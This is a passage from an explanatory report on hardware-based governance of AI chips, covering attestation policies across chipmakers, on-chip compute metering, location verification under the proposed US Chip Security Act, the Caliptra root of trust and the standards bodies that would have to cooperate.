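Under the weaker rule, somebody could open the debug port on one of those 20 servers, alter the running firmware, close the port and then attest. The operator chooses which server answers the owner's request, so a dishonest operator would pick one of the 20 every time. A policy that accepts any of several chips therefore protects against the operator only as well as its weakest accepted chip does.

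For a valuable secret, it usually makes more sense to exclude the weaker chips. An owner who also has less sensitive work can write a second, looser policy for it with a different decryption key, so that chips admitted under that policy never receive the more valuable model. If a chip's maker has promised better evidence in its next firmware, the owner can also grant an exemption with an end date.

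Excluding chips that fail the strictest policy also favours the maker that documents its evidence best, which among GPU makers is currently NVIDIA. An owner who wanted several suppliers so as to depend less on any one of them could end up with a single supplier again.

### Rules about the computation itself

A key service cannot enforce a limit on training runs, since a developer who trains its own model doesn't need the service's key. Governments have nevertheless started to write rules that depend on the size of a run, such as the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators still rely on the developer's own figures. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares the problem with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can measure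 how far a facility has enriched its uranium, but they can't find any physical difference in a data centre between a permitted computation and a forbidden one.

Much of the later work builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* In his design, the firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and the inspector can compare the snapshots with the declared runs. Governments also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can assemble a large stock of unrecorded chips. Inspectors can detect a violation only after it has happened, because the firmware doesn't block prohibited training.

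Later proposals add refusal. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), or FlexHEG, a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. It could verify compliance with many different rules and block forbidden operations. Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that counts a chip's computation:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
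|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Thousands of blocks across the chip each check a licence and count down a usage allowance | Each block is physically exposed |
| One guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure watches all the chip's traffic | One point of failure, and an unknown effect on speed |
| Existing performance counters | Firmware adapts counters that chips such as the H100 already have for debugging | Software can reach the counters, and nobody designed them to resist tampering |

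Ten thousand of the small blocks would use less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, since each block needs fewer than 40,000. Ansari still rates on-chip metering as needing research. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to become widespread.

Metering depends on coverage more than the other rules do, because each chip performs only part of a training run. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations uses 10,000 accelerators, each of which performs 10²¹. If 6,000 of them have meters and 4,000 come from a maker that doesn't offer any, the meters record 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run appears to fall below the threshold. The meters would also have to count operations the same way. If one maker counted an 8-bit operation as a full operation and another counted it as a quarter, they would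 report very different totals for the same work.

Proving which workload ran raises a similar problem. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector would sometimes have to repeat part of the training. Chips from different makers can round the same calculation differently, so the inspector needs either the same kind of accelerator or an agreed tolerance, and a dishonest developer could exploit the tolerance. Recording the program's path, as *WarpGuard* does, avoids the repeated work but slows the job considerably.

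The proposals acknowledge gaps in coverage. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the full FlexHEG system would mainly go into new chips, and older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says any on-chip method faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" and warns that a flaw might force the replacement of millions of expensive chips. It adds that a scheme based on locked chips has to begin with a search for chip factories, and perhaps for older computing clusters, probably by satellite and other less technical means. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the US government could give NVIDIA a defence contract to develop the mechanisms. That might produce good hardware, but only for NVIDIA's chips.

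Chinese chips are the hardest to cover. A foreign government can't order Huawei to add a meter, and a foreign inspector would have to trust Huawei's keys and firmware. Ansari argues that hardware governance is practical now because a few companies make the advanced chips, but that the time to act is running short and the necessary research takes years. Even the current concentration gives only limited control. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies.

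Ansari thinks a treaty should aim for tamper-evident hardware, which shows signs of interference, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. This is a less demanding standard than tamper-proof hardware, and makers in rival countries could probably meet it sooner. Each side would still have to let the other's inspectors examine its chips.

### The Chip Security Act

U.S. lawmakers have proposed a narrower rule that existing attestation keys can partly support. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate advanced AI chips sold abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill covers chips based on their export classification, which depends on performance, so it would apply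 to AMD's most powerful accelerators as well as NVIDIA's. It would not apply to an accelerator that Huawei makes and sells in China.

The bill allows site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a signal method that researchers have demonstrated on H100s. A trusted server at a known place challenges the chip, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. The server then measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

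maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds comes from within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A relay only adds delay, which makes the chip look further away. A thief who extracts the chip's signing key could defeat the method by answering from a computer near the server.

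The method would work on any vendor's chips that can sign a challenge, but it would be less precise on chips that sign slowly. If a controller takes 20 milliseconds to produce the signature, a reply that would have taken 10 milliseconds takes 30, and the distance limit grows to 4,500 km, which includes Shenzhen.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA did not confirm this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity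 and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The announcement makes the industry's technical objection hard to sustain for NVIDIA's chips, but it doesn't show whether other makers are ready.

A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

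The Chip Security Act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version of the act, the government would study tamper prevention and workload verification within a year of enactment, and could make such measures mandatory within two years after that.

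Critics and supporters of the proposed Chip Security Act both worry about how foreign buyers will react. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that location features would make American chips less secure and could harm allied countries that use them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the alternative is broad export restrictions, which would push customers towards Chinese chips. The supporters' argument is stronger for countries that could not otherwise get permission to buy. A customer who can already buy freely gains little from being tracked and may prefer a supplier that doesn't require it.

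### Who would have to agree

For an owner's five rules to work across makers, several organisations would each have to settle part of the problem.

| Organisation | What it would have to settle |
|---|---|
| DMTF | Which measurements a data-centre chip must report, and what each one covers |
| PCI-SIG | How a device shows that its link is encrypted and has the corrected version of IDE |
| CXL Consortium | Which memory-protection features an accelerator must support and report |
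| IETF | Common claims for devices, and how a verifier finds the matching reference values |
| Open Compute Project | Whether its profile requires the security version and the link's state |
| Linux kernel maintainers | One procedure for refusing a device that fails attestation |
| Chipmakers | Publishing reference values, explaining version numbers and allowing firmware review |

Some makers already do part of this. For example, NVIDIA marks which of the ConnectX-8's blocks it covers in CoRIM, the IETF's format for reference values. Other makers could publish similar lists without disclosing source code.

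The kernel matters because it is what refuses devices inside most confidential VMs. In *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption*, Poirier (2025) told a Linux developers' conference that two pieces of kernel work could not yet coexist. One authenticates devices and passes the evidence to ordinary programs. The other, the shared TSM code in Linux 6.19, attaches devices to confidential VMs but could not yet authenticate them. One conflict occurs when a device resets, because the authentication code starts again and breaks the SPDM session that the TSM code relies on.

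Poirier proposed combining them. The VM would authenticate a device after locking its settings and before accepting it. A program in the VM could send the evidence to an outside verifier and, if the verifier approves, add the device's certificate to a list that the kernel trusts. The kernel would then admit the device. It would admit or refuse every maker's accelerator at the same point, and only the outside verifier would need to handle the differences between them.

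#### Caliptra and firmware review

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing through the Open Compute Project in 2022. Chipmakers build it into their own processors or accelerators. It starts from read-only code, measures the chip's other firmware before that firmware runs, derives keys in the DICE style and signs the chip's attestation evidence. Outsiders can inspect its circuit design and firmware, which they cannot do with most of the security processors described so far.

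If several makers adopted Caliptra, verifiers would receive evidence from similar code, and reviewers could examine that code once for every maker. Each maker would still certify its own chips and control the rest of its firmware, so Caliptra wouldn't determine what "debugging off" means on a particular GPU. Customers also can't easily confirm that the finished silicon matches the published design. Ansari reports that the FlexHEG designers recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open root of trust, as a starting point for the guarantee processor.

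A flaw in Caliptra's common code could affect every chip that uses it, whereas the earlier calculation for two makers' firmware assumed that one flaw would affect only one maker. Each maker would still hold its own certificate keys, so someone who stole one maker's keys could not use them to impersonate another's chips.

The Open Compute Project runs a review scheme called SAFE for firmware that must stay closed. An approved security firm examines a maker's firmware in confidence and publishes a short signed report that identifies the reviewed release by its hash. A device's token can point to these reports, so the owner could add a rule that accepts only reviewed releases. The owner would then have to trust that the firm is competent and that the maker showed it the right code, which is still better than trusting the maker alone.

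### Why makers might cooperate, and why they might not

The strongest pressure to adopt a common profile comes from large buyers. A cloud company with accelerators from four suppliers has to maintain an adapter for each one, and it can refuse to buy chips that don't follow the profile. Smaller makers have a reason to follow it too, because a new accelerator that works with existing verifiers is easier to sell to a bank or a government. Caliptra also suits makers, because customers choose accelerators mainly for speed and price, and few would pay extra for a proprietary root of trust.

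Chip makers have reasons to keep their firmware closed. Source code can reveal how a chip schedules its work, and a maker may fear that reviewers will find flaws it would have to disclose. Even a list of reference values can reveal information. Attackers can infer from a sudden rise in the security version number that the previous release has a flaw worth looking for. Confidential review with delayed publication reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

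Vendors that control their whole stack gain the least from common rules. Google could attest its own TPU servers in a private format while its own software was the only verifier. NVIDIA now sells host processors, GPUs and the links between them, so it can offer customers a complete system under its own keys, and common rules would make it easier for those customers to replace one part with a competitor's. The incentive changes when a company's hardware runs in its customers' data centres. If Google places TPU 8tx there, those customers will have reason to ask for evidence they can verify themselves.

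A US export rule on chip location would give every American chipmaker a legal reason to support authenticated identity, and the government could use the results to approve more sales. But the same rule would give foreign customers a reason to distrust the feature. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, when the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. NVIDIA responded that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. A licence check in the chip, as Foster proposes, would be the kind of control NVIDIA said its products did not have.

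SPDM is an international standard, so a Chinese maker such as Huawei could still use it and report its firmware in the same fields as AMD. The disagreement would be over whose root certificates a verifier accepts. A Chinese operator and an American one could apply identical rules about firmware, versions and debugging, yet each could reject every chip the other approves.
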